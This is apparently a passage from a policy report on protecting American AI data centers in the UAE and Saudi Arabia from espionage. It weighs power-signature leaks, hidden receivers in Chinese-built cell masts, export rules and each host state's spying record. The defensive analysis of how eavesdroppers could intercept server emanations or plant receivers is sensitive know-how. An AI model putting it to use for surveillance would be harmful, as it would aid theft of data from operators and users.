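**Cleared maintenance crews** would reduce the need for visits by the host state's technicians. Keeping four people on duty around the clock would take about 17 employees and cost about $5 million a year, assuming $300,000 each for pay, housing and travel. A purely commercial tenant cannot get security clearances for its staff, so it would have to vet them itself. The crews could maintain pumps, filters and cables inside the fence, but the utility would still maintain its own lines. Local safety rules might also require local inspectors, whom the crews would have to escort.

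**On-site generation** could remove the grid connection. At the price per megawatt of the new Abu Dhabi plant, 200 megawatts would cost about $160 million, though small plants usually cost more per megawatt and the campus would need spare generators. If the generators burned gas, most of the host's access would move to the pipeline. The gas company would know the average load but would probably have trouble detecting once-a-second swings, because the gas in the pipe smooths out rapid changes. The host could also cut off the gas. Solar panels and batteries would avoid the pipeline but take up a lot of land, and many operators would want a backup grid connection, which would restore the host's access through the grid.

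**Battery buffering** is the only one of these remedies that targets the training rhythm directly. A battery or similar store supplies power while the chips calculate and recharges while they pause, so the grid sees a steady load. Suppose a 200-megawatt hall swings by 58 percent of its average 1.2 times a second, with equal high and low periods. The store would need to hold only about 7 kilowatt-hours for each swing, roughly a tenth of an electric car's battery. But it would have to deliver or absorb 58 megawatts and complete more than 100,000 cycles a day, which would wear out ordinary batteries quickly, so capacitors or flywheels might work better.

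The buffer's cost is mainly in the power electronics, replacement parts and energy lost in each cycle. A campus might install one anyway, since grid companies also want steadier loads. The utility would still know the total energy use, but it could not see how the chips' power draw rises and falls unless it could measure on their side of the buffer. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the buffer itself would also reveal this pattern, so the tenant would have to keep the utility's instruments and technicians away from the buffer and everything on the chips' side of it.

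## Foreign-built network equipment near a campus

The carriers that serve the Gulf campuses buy much of their equipment abroad, some of it from China. An Emirati carrier's mast near an American-run server hall could contain radios from Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. China might then have a foothold beside the campus without owning land or sending diplomats there.

### What a mobile mast offers a spy

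An emanation rating depends partly on whether someone could keep a receiver near the target without getting caught. A stranger in a parked van stands out in the desert. A mobile base station, the radio site that connects phones to a network, does not, and it already has most of what a hidden receiver would need:

- antennas high above the ground, with sensitive receivers attached
- mains electricity, usually with backup batteries
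- a permanent data link, so nobody has to come back for a recording
- a legitimate reason for engineers to visit and for the vendor to send new software

A receiver inside a working base station would put no specialist at risk, and a patrol would see only a mast. Empty ground that passes the Air Force's 2001 deterrence test for inspectable space might therefore fail it once a mast is built there.

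A base station that can receive phones several kilometers away would have far more trouble picking up emissions from a server, especially one behind a metal wall and among thousands of similar machines. The station's filters block most frequencies that phones don't use. At most of the frequencies phones do use, US limits on stray emissions from commercial computers work out to roughly 0.3 microwatts in a one-megahertz band. A phone can transmit at 0.2 watts, more than 600,000 times as much.

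A mast also draws power from the local grid. If it shared a substation with a campus, equipment in the mast might detect a large training run from the mains voltage, as a utility could, without an antenna.

### Three claims about Chinese equipment

Arguments about Huawei often merge three claims that need different evidence and different defenses.

**Chinese equipment carries compromised traffic.** This claim is about calls and files that customers deliberately send over the network. In the best-known allegation, Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Ethiopia had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union denied this. In C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the UAE is trying to balance*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, argues that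 Chinese law lets the government obtain anything that passes through Chinese companies. The chief technology officer of du, one of the two Emirati carriers, said in 2019 that du had seen no evidence of security holes specific to 5G. A campus tenant can largely avoid the problem by encrypting data before it leaves the hall.

**Chinese network equipment near a campus could contain a receiver that picks up stray emissions from the servers.** Encrypting network traffic would not prevent this, because the emissions come from the servers themselves. The closest public evidence is an FBI finding that Huawei equipment near US bases could pick up military radio. But military radios transmit on purpose, and no published experiment has shown an ordinary base station recovering data from a computer's stray emissions.

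There is no public evidence that anyone has used foreign-built network equipment to pick up emanations from a data center, in the Gulf or anywhere else. This is only weak reassurance, because a government that discovered such a receiver might well keep it secret.

A threat rating does not necessarily require proof of past use, since the 1995 list of threatening countries apparently included some for their capabilities alone. If officials still reason that way, showing that China could use a mast as a receiver might be enough to affect a rating.

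### Huawei equipment near US bases and missile fields

The FBI's investigation became public in July 2022 through Lillis's CNN report, *FBI investigation determined Chinese-made Huawei equipment could disrupt US nuclear arsenal communications*. More than a dozen current and former officials and other sources described the investigation anonymously.

The investigation dated to at least the Obama administration. Agents had noticed Chinese equipment spreading on cell towers along Interstate 25 in Colorado and Montana and on roads into Nebraska, a region with many nuclear missile silos. Viaero, the largest regional carrier, signed a contract with Huawei in late 2011 and eventually installed Huawei's equipment on about 1,000 towers in five states.

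Investigators first searched for deals that made no sense as investments, said John Lenkart, a former senior FBI agent. Huawei seemed to be selling equipment at a loss near military sites. The FBI then examined the equipment, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had certified for civilian use. According to Lillis's sources, the equipment could recognize and disrupt communications on frequencies reserved for the Defense Department, including those of the command that oversees nuclear weapons.

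Huawei denied that its equipment could operate on military frequencies and said it had never been involved in a malicious cyber incident. China also denied spying. Viaero's chief executive doubted that Chinese intelligence could exploit the equipment, because Viaero had taken over maintenance soon after installation. The War Zone's *Nuclear Experts Question Possible Effects Of Chinese Cell Towers* covered doubts about the danger to the missile silos. It was unclear whether US intelligence agencies had determined that anyone intercepted data through the towers and sent it to China.

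Eduardo Rojas, who runs a radio laboratory at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told CNN that hiding such a function would not be hard. A device could meet the FCC's rules in testing and start listening on other frequencies only after a trigger. To prove that a device did this, experts would have to take it apart down to its semiconductors. So an ordinary inspection of a mast near a campus could miss a hidden receiver.

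From about 2014, Viaero also streamed live weather and traffic video from cameras on the towers, which happened to show military vehicles moving between bases. US intelligence agencies determined that people in China were watching the streams and probably recording them. This is the best evidence that anyone in China exploited the towers, and it involved public video rather than hidden radio receivers.

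The government's response was slow:

- **2019:** The White House learned of the findings, and the FCC moved to stop small carriers from using Huawei equipment.
- **2020:** Congress approved $1.9 billion to remove Huawei equipment and that of ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer.
- **2021:** The Commerce Department opened its own investigation. It subpoenaed Huawei, according to SiliconANGLE's *U.S. investigates claims Huawei is spying on military communications* (2022). One of Reuters' sources said officials feared that the equipment could reveal military drills and the readiness of bases.
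- **July 2022:** Carriers had applied to remove some 24,000 pieces of equipment but had not removed any under the program, which was more than $3 billion short.
- **December 2024:** Congress authorized about $3 billion more.

The Gulf case differs in its timing because Emirati carriers chose Huawei for 5G years before anyone announced the Abu Dhabi campus. Huawei therefore cannot have won those contracts in order to watch the campus. But an unusually cheap offer, made after May 2025, to build masts beside a campus would deserve the kind of scrutiny that the FBI applied in Colorado.

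### The Emirati F-35 purchase

In the Gulf, the best-documented dispute over Huawei concerns fighter jets. After the UAE agreed to normalize relations with Israel in 2020, the first Trump administration offered it 50 F-35s, armed drones and other weapons for about $23 billion. Bloomberg's *Biden Prods UAE to Dump Huawei, Sowing Doubts on Key F-35 Sale* reports that in the negotiations in 2021, the Biden administration asked the Emirates to remove Huawei equipment from their networks within four years, before the first jets arrived. Emirati officials wanted more time and an alternative at a similar price.

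The American concern was mainly about data on the ground. Andreas Krieg of King's College London told C4ISRNET that servers with Chinese technology could end up storing detailed records of every flight. He added that military and civilian signals might use different frequencies but would still pass through the same mast. Sharing a mast puts one operator's equipment within meters of another's antennas, though it does not let one operator read the other's encrypted messages.

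In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks. An Emirati official cited "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions, and cost/benefit analysis" (Salem, Hansler and Alkhaldi, CNN, *UAE suspends multi-billion dollar weapons deal in sign of growing frustration*). TRT World (2021) reported that Emirati officials objected to American limits on how and where they could use the jets. Huawei was therefore one of several obstacles, and the public accounts do not show how much it mattered. The purchase was still stalled in 2024, according to *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024). The UAE had meanwhile ordered 80 French Rafale fighters, and in October 2026 it reached another Rafale deal (Rahman and Rose, 2026, *UAE and France deepen defence ties with Rafale F5 fighter-jet deal*).

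The UAE was more accommodating about a single site. Washington suspected that a Chinese facility being built at an Abu Dhabi port had a military purpose. Anwar Gargash, a presidential adviser, said the Emirates disagreed but had stopped the work because their main ally was worried. This suggests that Abu Dhabi would be more willing to remove Chinese equipment from around one campus than from a national network.

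By contrast, the Trump administration approved the sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia for $24.3 billion in September 2026, according to AFP's *US approves sale of 48 F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia*. The sale still needed approval from Congress, according to The National's *Trump administration clears way for sale of F-35 fighter jets* (2026). The Irish Times' *Trump administration approves $24bn sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the administration approved the sale even though US intelligence officers were worried about Chinese espionage. ynet Global's *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology* (2026) described Pentagon assessments that the kingdom's Chinese telecom equipment could expose the jet's systems. Approval to export sensitive technology to a country is therefore poor evidence that Washington considers the technical threat there low.

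### Chinese networks, clouds and ports in the Gulf

The table lists the main Chinese projects in the two countries. Most of the information dates from 2016 to 2023, so some of it may be out of date.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile networks | du and e& have both used Huawei for 5G | stc and Zain have both used Huawei for 5G |
| Clouds | Alibaba Cloud in Dubai | Huawei Cloud in Riyadh; an Alibaba joint venture with stc |
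| Ports | COSCO, a Chinese state shipping company, has a terminal at Khalifa Port, Abu Dhabi | COSCO has a minority stake in a Jeddah terminal |

The Pentagon assessments suggest that Chinese equipment was still common in Saudi networks in 2026. It is less clear how much remains in the Emirates, where the four-year period in the American request would have ended in 2025. Huawei also did more than sell radios there. In 2019 the Emirati telecommunications regulator hired it to open a laboratory in Dubai for 5G and connected devices.

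The port and the Dubai cloud are too far away to matter for emanations from the Abu Dhabi campus. Khalifa Port is about 60 kilometers from Al Dhafra Air Base, which is next to the campus. In open air, a signal would be 360,000 times weaker at that distance than at 100 meters. Riyadh needs a closer look, because Humain has planned data centers in the same city as Huawei's cloud, and two companies can rent halls in neighboring buildings or the same building.

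Cell masts are the network equipment most likely to be close to a campus. Phones need a mast within a few kilometers for good 5G service, and a site with thousands of construction workers probably needs several, so some are likely to be near the fence or inside it. Carriers do not normally publish which manufacturer's radios are on which mast, so outsiders cannot measure the distance from a campus to the nearest Huawei equipment.

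### Embassies and commercial masts

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's SCIF specification warns that extra countermeasures may be necessary in areas with a "diplomatic presence of high and critical technical threat countries". It does not define the size of these areas. The 1993 emanation rules used 200 meters in one special case. China's ratings are secret, but China is an obvious candidate for a high or critical rating.

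A foreign government can bring equipment into its embassy under diplomatic seal, install it on the roof and operate it for decades, because the host state cannot search an embassy without permission. According to Lillis, US officials saw a similar danger in 2017, when China offered to build a $100 million garden at the National Arboretum in Washington. The plan included a 70-foot pagoda on one of the city's highest points, two miles from the Capitol. China wanted to ship the materials in diplomatic pouches, which customs officers may not examine. Federal officials quietly cancelled the project.

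| | Threat country's embassy | Office of a company from that country | Host carrier's mast with that country's equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the site | Foreign government | Company | Carrier |
| Can host police search it? | Only with consent | Yes, with legal grounds | Yes, with legal grounds |
| Can customs inspect incoming equipment? | Not in the diplomatic pouch | Yes | Yes |
| Can the host order the equipment out? | Not easily | Yes | Yes |

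By these measures, a commercial mast belongs in a different class from an embassy, because the host can open the cabinet, replace the radios or switch off the vendor's remote access, and could let Americans take part. If the Americans could reach the mast with less than an hour's notice and had authority to remove a device, the mast might count as inspectable space.

The legal power to search equipment is less useful if inspectors cannot recognize what they find. The FCC certified equipment that the FBI later judged capable of listening on military frequencies, and a software update can change a device the day after an inspection. A mast that Huawei's engineers maintain unsupervised and update remotely therefore poses a threat closer to an embassy's than its legal status suggests. It is less worrying if the carrier's own staff maintain the mast and test updates before installing them.

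A reviewer could take a mast into account without calling it a diplomatic site. The specification's duty to identify a building's neighbors extends beyond diplomats, so it could cover a Chinese company's office or a rooftop base station next to a small city data center. It applies less clearly to a mast in open desert, but a CTTA could consider one under the general duty to weigh a facility's location.

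### G42's removal of Chinese hardware

G42 used to equip its data centers with Huawei hardware. In 2024, it began dismantling that hardware and selling its Chinese investments (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, Il Foglio). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the same year.

Mattone also describes a more serious allegation, which the Financial Times reported in October 2025. According to a 2022 US intelligence assessment, G42 had transferred technology to Huawei, and China then used that technology to improve air-to-air missiles. G42 called the accusation false and defamatory. If the assessment was right, G42's ties with Huawei went well beyond buying equipment, and removing the hardware would not show that all of those ties had ended.

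Microsoft and G42 signed a binding security agreement as part of the investment, but Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, found that G42 removed the Huawei equipment voluntarily and not because of that agreement. The agreement seems to cover only the cloud systems that Microsoft operates in G42's data centers. Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, had no equivalent agreement when Chavez wrote. A voluntary removal can be thorough, but the company can also reverse it.

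Export licenses could have made the removal compulsory. Chavez expected the licenses for chips going to both Gulf countries to ban Chinese technology and personnel and give the United States inspection rights. But *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a July rule in the Federal Register, lets G42 buy advanced chips without individual licenses, so there may no longer be a license to attach such conditions to. The rule has no terms about network equipment on or near a site. It lets approved American companies import security equipment for their Emirati data centers, such as thermal cameras, that could help guards watch the fence.

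The Bureau of Industry and Security's chip rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires data centers to check whether their customers have Chinese owners, in order to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. A campus with no Chinese customers could still have a Huawei mast at its gate. No public US requirement appears to cover such masts, though Washington may have privately agreed on stricter terms with Abu Dhabi.

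### What changes outside the fence

Removing Chinese hardware from a campus reduces the danger inside it. A network switch three meters from a server rack can receive a leaked signal far more easily than a mast one kilometer away, where the signal would be about 110,000 times weaker in open air. The switch may also share power and data cables with the servers. Replacing it removes one of the best hiding places for a receiver and keeps an untrusted device away from the tenant's traffic.

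Almost nothing changes outside the fence, because G42 does not own the national mobile networks, and du and e& can keep the same radios, software and maintenance contracts. The threat rating would presumably stay the same too, because it describes a location and not the equipment one company has chosen. A CTTA might recommend less protection for the cleaned-up building, but only because the building had become less exposed.

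A developer could pay the carriers to replace the nearest equipment. The American removal program gives a rough price. In 2022 its $1.9 billion would have covered about 40 percent of the cost of replacing 24,000 pieces, which puts the full cost at about $200,000 per piece. If the land within a kilometer of the Abu Dhabi campus had a dozen masts with eight pieces of Huawei equipment each, replacing all 96 would cost about $19 million, or about 0.3 percent of a $6 billion phase.

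Most of that money might be wasted, since the Air Force's 2001 distances suggest that ordinary leaked signals would already be too weak to pick up at most of those masts. The masts inside the campus should come first. A tenant could ask for a private mobile network with equipment from a trusted supplier, or at least for a ban on masts within 100 meters of a server hall. New radios from Finland or Sweden would not keep out the host state, which would still control the carrier.

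Nearby masts would matter more if Emirati officials spread the later phases over smaller sites. On a plot 100 meters across in a town, a neighbor's rooftop mast could be 60 meters from the servers. The developer would need cooperation from the carrier, and perhaps from the building owner, to inspect the mast.

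## Rating the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by the public criteria

Nobody outside government can look up the grades for Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, but public documents give a fair idea of what officials consider. The group that asked for the 1995 threat list wanted to know each government's ability and motivation to intercept emanations. The legible words of the 1993 definitions seem to concern ties with the United States and the consequences of discovery. The State Department's manual also counts foreign intelligence services that operate in the host country. That gives five questions to ask about each country:

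- Do its own services have the skill to intercept emanations?
- Do they have a motive to steal from American AI companies?
- How close is its government to Washington?
- What would it lose if Washington caught it spying?
- How freely can other countries' services work on its soil?

The answers are a reconstruction. They can show which grades the public evidence would support, but not which grade either country actually has.

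### Emirati spying by computer

In January 2019 Reuters revealed Project Raven, a team in Abu Dhabi that hacked phones and computers for the Emirati government. More than a dozen former US intelligence operatives worked on it, at first for an American contractor and from 2016 for DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company. In 2016 and 2017 the team used a tool called Karma to collect messages, photos and locations from the iPhones of hundreds of people, including the emir of Qatar and a Yemeni winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. A former NSA analyst on the team told Reuters that it had also targeted Americans.

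In September 2021 three of the former operatives agreed to pay $1.685 million in a deal with the US Justice Department that suspended their prosecution. Prosecutors said that DarkMatter employees whom the three supervised had broken into computers and phones around the world, including some in the United States.

The UAE has also used commercial spyware. In August 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist. The spyware was Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, and Citizen Lab thought the Emirati government was probably responsible. In December 2020 Citizen Lab reported that Pegasus customers had hacked the phones of 36 people at Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, and attributed 15 of those hacks to the UAE with medium confidence. In 2021 an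 English court found that agents of the ruler of Dubai had used Pegasus against his former wife and her lawyers, which he denied.

In December 2019 The New York Times reported that US officials considered ToTok, a popular messaging app, an Emirati spying tool, but the app's creators denied this. The Associated Press then found that the only registered shareholder of the company behind the app was G42, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had previously run a DarkMatter subsidiary.

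Two points favor a lower grade. First, all of this spying was done by computer, so it doesn't show that the UAE can intercept emanations. Hackers can work from another continent, but an emanation team needs radio engineers and sensitive receivers close to the target. Second, the government got much of its hacking ability from American veterans and an Israeli supplier, which suggests that it had little of its own in 2016.

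However, a government that could hire NSA-trained hackers could probably hire radio specialists too. The UAE already has some experts in a related field, since its state defense group, EDGE, includes an electronic warfare company called SIGN4L. A state can also get a receiver close to a target much more easily on its own territory.

### What Abu Dhabi might want from a campus

Most known Emirati targets were dissidents, journalists and rival governments, not technology companies. But according to a November 2022 Washington Post story, a US intelligence report on Emirati efforts to influence American policy described former US intelligence and military officials helping the UAE watch American companies as well as dissidents and politicians.

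The UAE also has less need to steal AI than most countries because it can buy so much. MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. Its stake in OpenAI is a reason to keep the company's weights from competitors, but a secret copy that stayed in Abu Dhabi would do little harm to the shares' value and might help the state-funded laboratory that develops the UAE's Falcon models.

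A thief also needs chips to run a stolen model. The UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, can now buy advanced American chips without a license, so a chip shortage is less of an obstacle than it used to be.

The past cases suggest more interest in spying on people than in stealing model weights, but that is a weak reason to expect interception of emanations. A service that hacked activists' phones might also want to know what they ask a chatbot, and text is small enough for a slow leak to carry. At 5 kilobits per second, a leak could carry 2.25 million characters in an hour. However, picking one user's words out of the emissions of a busy data hall would be far harder than hacking that person's phone.

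### The July 2026 export rule

The best evidence of close relations is the US rule that eased exports to the UAE on July 10, 2026. It moved the country from two restricted groups into Country Group A:5, which consists largely of NATO members and other allies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the UAE is the only A:5 member outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which supplier countries agree on what to restrict. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in A:5.

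The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), gives two main reasons for easing the controls. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since 2024, and it helped the United States in the war with Iran. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also cites Emirati investments in the United States worth more than $1 trillion and the UAE's commitment to protect sensitive technology. A US export control officer works in the country to watch for illegal resale.

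These are good reasons to consider the UAE a friend, but none of them concerns interception. Export controls are meant to keep chips out of China and do not address whether someone in Abu Dhabi could pick up the signals those chips emit.

Some press coverage gave the impression that the whole country could now buy chips freely, as National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) noted. In fact, the final recipient and every end user of the chips must have approval. The rule approves these recipients:

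- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, until April 6, 2027

MGX is not on the list, but the bureau said that it intends to "favorably review" license applications involving the firm.

To keep their status, G42 and Core42 have to become US companies by the April deadline or apply again. The rule does not define a US company. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that G42 planned to become one, with mostly American owners. The UAE has also committed to match its AI build-out with investments in American data centers.

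If G42 were an American company, US courts and Congress could control it more easily, for example by ordering it to exclude certain contractors or admit American inspectors to its halls. But the land and the police would still be Emirati. The change would help most if G42 also controlled the ground between the buildings, because an American tenant would then negotiate access with a company under US law.

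The rule also changes who reviews security. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, normally helps review export license applications. For additions to the new Emirati list, the commerce secretary has to consult only the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and must decide within 30 days. The secretary could still ask the NSA about emanations, but the rule doesn't require it. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration about licenses for companies such as G42.

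### Objections to the rule

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the deal corrupt. She said Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, another Democrat, also raised the possibility of an illegal exchange of favors. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the investment had influenced it.

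If Warren is right, the rule partly reflects private interests and is weaker evidence of trust between the two governments. A grade based on the strength of their relationship might then be too generous.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, praised the UAE's help against Iran but said this did not mean it had "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure", a point that bears more directly on emanations. But Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). An Emirati minister described the decision as recognition of the country's export controls (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*). Al Kaissi and the minister both have an interest in the rule, and good export controls would not stop an eavesdropper.

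Congress may tighten the terms again. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026, leading members of both parties pressed for new chip controls in the annual defense bill, according to Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026). The export rules no longer include their only category for model weights. The Biden administration created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it. The bureau's November 2026 rule removed the category, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

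### Security terms at the Emirati campus

The most detailed public account of security terms in the UAE concerns Microsoft. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, it took a seat on G42's board, and the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement in which they made security commitments to the US and Emirati governments. The full text of the agreement is not public.

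In May 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described some of the terms to Reuters. G42 has to check who its customers are, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it does not have to rely on Emirati courts. Smith also said Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault" for its most sensitive technology. This would be a physically separate part of a data center, with restricted access, for the AI chips and model weights.

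An inner vault would help protect against visitors and technicians. Its protection against emanations would depend on its walls and what passes through them, and Microsoft has not said the vault would include shielding. The public description also does not mention a right to search neighboring buildings or land. London arbitration could make a breach expensive, but it takes months, and a reviewer needs to know whether guards can reach a suspicious cabinet within an hour.

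The agreement apparently covers only Microsoft's cloud systems, so it would not protect OpenAI's halls. No public document describes a similar agreement for Stargate UAE, though OpenAI may have negotiated its own terms with G42 and both governments. If those terms include control of the surrounding ground, OpenAI's halls could be much better protected than the public record suggests.

### What discovery would cost the UAE

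The UAE would have a lot to lose if the United States caught it spying on the campus. The United States could remove G42 from the approved list or let its status expire in April, and the 5-gigawatt project would be of little use without chips. American companies might also leave. This favors a lower grade, provided that the UAE's leaders think the United States would do these things.

The record is mixed. Project Raven became public in 2019, but the first Trump administration still offered the UAE F-35s the following year. In 2021, the US penalized three former operatives but not the Emirati government. Mattone reported that the Biden administration considered putting G42 on the Entity List, which restricts exports to companies that threaten US security. Instead, G42 received an investment from Microsoft after agreeing to move away from Chinese suppliers.

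Private companies sometimes reacted more strongly. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, refused in 2019 to trust DarkMatter to certify websites. OpenAI or Oracle could likewise move its most valuable models out of Abu Dhabi without waiting for the U.S. government to act.

A passive receiver is also fairly unlikely to be discovered, because it leaves so little evidence. If the police did find one in a plant room, the government could blame a contractor or another country. So the expected harm to the government from spying is much smaller than the harm it would suffer if exposed.

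### Other countries' spies in the UAE

The UAE trades with nearly every country, which makes it a convenient place for foreign intelligence officers. In April 2023 the Associated Press reported on a leaked US document in which Russian intelligence officers claimed that the Emirati security service had agreed to work with them against American and British agencies. The UAE called this categorically false. The document recorded only the officers' claim, which may have been a boast.

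China is the greater concern for AI. Emirati mobile networks contain Chinese equipment, and the status of the disputed port facility is uncertain. The UAE stopped work there in 2021 as a concession to Washington, but The Washington Post reported in April 2023 that leaked US intelligence documents described renewed construction about a year after the halt.

Iran has less room to operate in the UAE, because it attacked the country's data centers in March 2026 and Emirati police have strong reason to look for its agents. A stranger would also find it hard to work unnoticed in Abu Dhabi, where the Falcon Eye surveillance system, in operation since 2016, connects thousands of cameras. The system would help little against an engineer with a valid pass and a Chinese employer, and it would offer no protection against spies working for the Emirati government.

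### Saudi Arabia's insiders and spyware

The best-documented Saudi operation against an American technology company used the company's own employees. In 2014 and 2015, people working for the kingdom recruited two men at Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo, an American who managed media partnerships, received a luxury watch and about $300,000 for passing on users' private information. Between May and November 2015, Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts, including those of government critics. A jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Alzabarah had left for Saudi Arabia before prosecutors charged him.

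Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia has apparently used Pegasus. In October 2018, Citizen Lab found that the spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, and linked the operator to Saudi Arabia. In the Al Jazeera case, Citizen Lab attributed 18 of the hacked phones to a Saudi operator, again with medium confidence.

A more contested case involves Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Consultants hired by Bezos concluded with medium to high confidence that malware had reached his phone in May 2018 in a video from the Saudi crown prince's WhatsApp account. The consultants did not find the malware, and other experts considered the evidence inconclusive. Saudi Arabia called the allegation absurd. Bezos also owned The Washington Post, which published columns by the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, so any hackers were not necessarily after Amazon's technology.

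These cases again involve computers and insiders, not emanations. Saudi Arabia might merit a lower grade than the UAE because no public case shows it running a technical team as capable as Project Raven. But the lack of a public case is weak evidence that its secret services have no such team, and the kingdom has both money and a state-owned defense electronics company.

The Twitter case is more relevant to a server hall than the spyware is. Saudi Arabia was willing to pay employees of an American company, in the United States, for data the company would not hand over. A technician in Riyadh would be easier to approach, because the technician's family and residence permit may depend on the state. An insider could copy files directly or put a receiver beside the servers. The risk of a planted receiver might raise the technical threat rating, but it is unclear whether it would affect the TEMPEST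 grade.

Saudi Arabia's possible motives are similar to the UAE's. It is developing Arabic language models and wants to sell computing power to the world. But it can buy access to American AI, and stealing from xAI or Amazon could ruin the business Humain is trying to build. As with the UAE, the known targets of its spying were mostly critics of the government, so customers' conversations could interest Saudi intelligence more than model weights would.

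### Chip approvals and security terms in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has close ties to the United States but lacks the UAE's export privileges. In November 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a defense agreement and an AI partnership, and President Trump announced that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally. That month, the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain. Hancock reported that Humain had said earlier on the day of the approval that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The approval therefore covered about 6 percent of the planned purchase.

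Saudi Arabia still needs licenses for advanced chips. It is in Country Group D:4, one of the groups for which the November 2026 rule restored the license requirement, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule exempts American-owned buyers in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but not in Saudi Arabia.

In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller program of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, with the first installations due before the end of the year. An unnamed US customer is to get 50 megawatts of the capacity, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer's identity could matter a lot, because a cloud company might have its own guards and technicians in the hall, while a small AI firm might rely entirely on Humain's.

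The Commerce Department made the 2025 approvals for both companies conditional on strict security and reporting requirements that it did not publish. These may include inspections or restrictions on Chinese equipment. No public document mentions shielding, inspectable space or a CTTA review at any Humain site.

The license requirement can improve security because each new application gives U.S. officials a chance to ask for better terms, such as American control of the substation or a right to search neighboring halls. The United States gave up much of that leverage in the UAE in July, though G42's April deadline restores some of it. Saudi Arabia's weaker relationship with the United States could therefore lead to better protection at its data centers, if officials use the leverage for that purpose.

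Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that Nvidia's deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments and should survive Huang's departure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected Nvidia to pay more attention to compliance, including checks on how customers use its chips. Such checks could bring more inspectors to a Saudi site, but they would look for missing chips and banned customers, not hidden receivers.

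### Discovery and foreign services in Saudi Arabia

Riyadh would also lose a lot if a hidden receiver were discovered, since most of the chips it wants still need approval. But past scandals give it some reason to expect that relations with the United States would recover. In 2021 US intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved the 2018 operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. The Biden administration imposed sanctions and visa bans on other Saudis but not on him, and in November 2025 he was a guest at the White House. The Twitter case led to charges against individuals and had no obvious effect on relations.

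Chinese companies have a strong position in Saudi Arabia. Huawei has networks and a cloud region there, and Saudi money has also gone into Chinese companies. In 2024 the venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, invested in Zhipu AI, one of China's leading model developers. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. Such an investment brings Chinese AI engineers and Saudi officials into regular contact, though it does not give Chinese spies access to a Humain hall.

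Iran reopened its embassy in Riyadh in June 2023, after seven years without relations, though the 2026 war may have reduced the embassy's staff or closed it again. The Saudi state has long treated Iranian spying as a serious crime. In December 2016 a court sentenced 15 people to death for it, in a trial that human rights groups condemned as unfair. As in the UAE, the police are likely to be much more eager to catch an Iranian agent than a Chinese one, since arresting a Chinese agent could offend China.

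### How the grade depends on the host's role

The 1993 fragments suggest a rule for using these answers to rate a location's TEMPEST threat environment. The threat is high if some service there has the skill and motive to intercept emanations and little to lose from discovery. It is medium if that service would lose a lot from discovery, and low if no capable service is likely to take the risk. The real definitions may be quite different, but this rule is consistent with the words that survive.

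If a receiver were hidden in a plant room next to an American server hall, its effect on the threat rating would depend on who put it there and what the host state would do about it.

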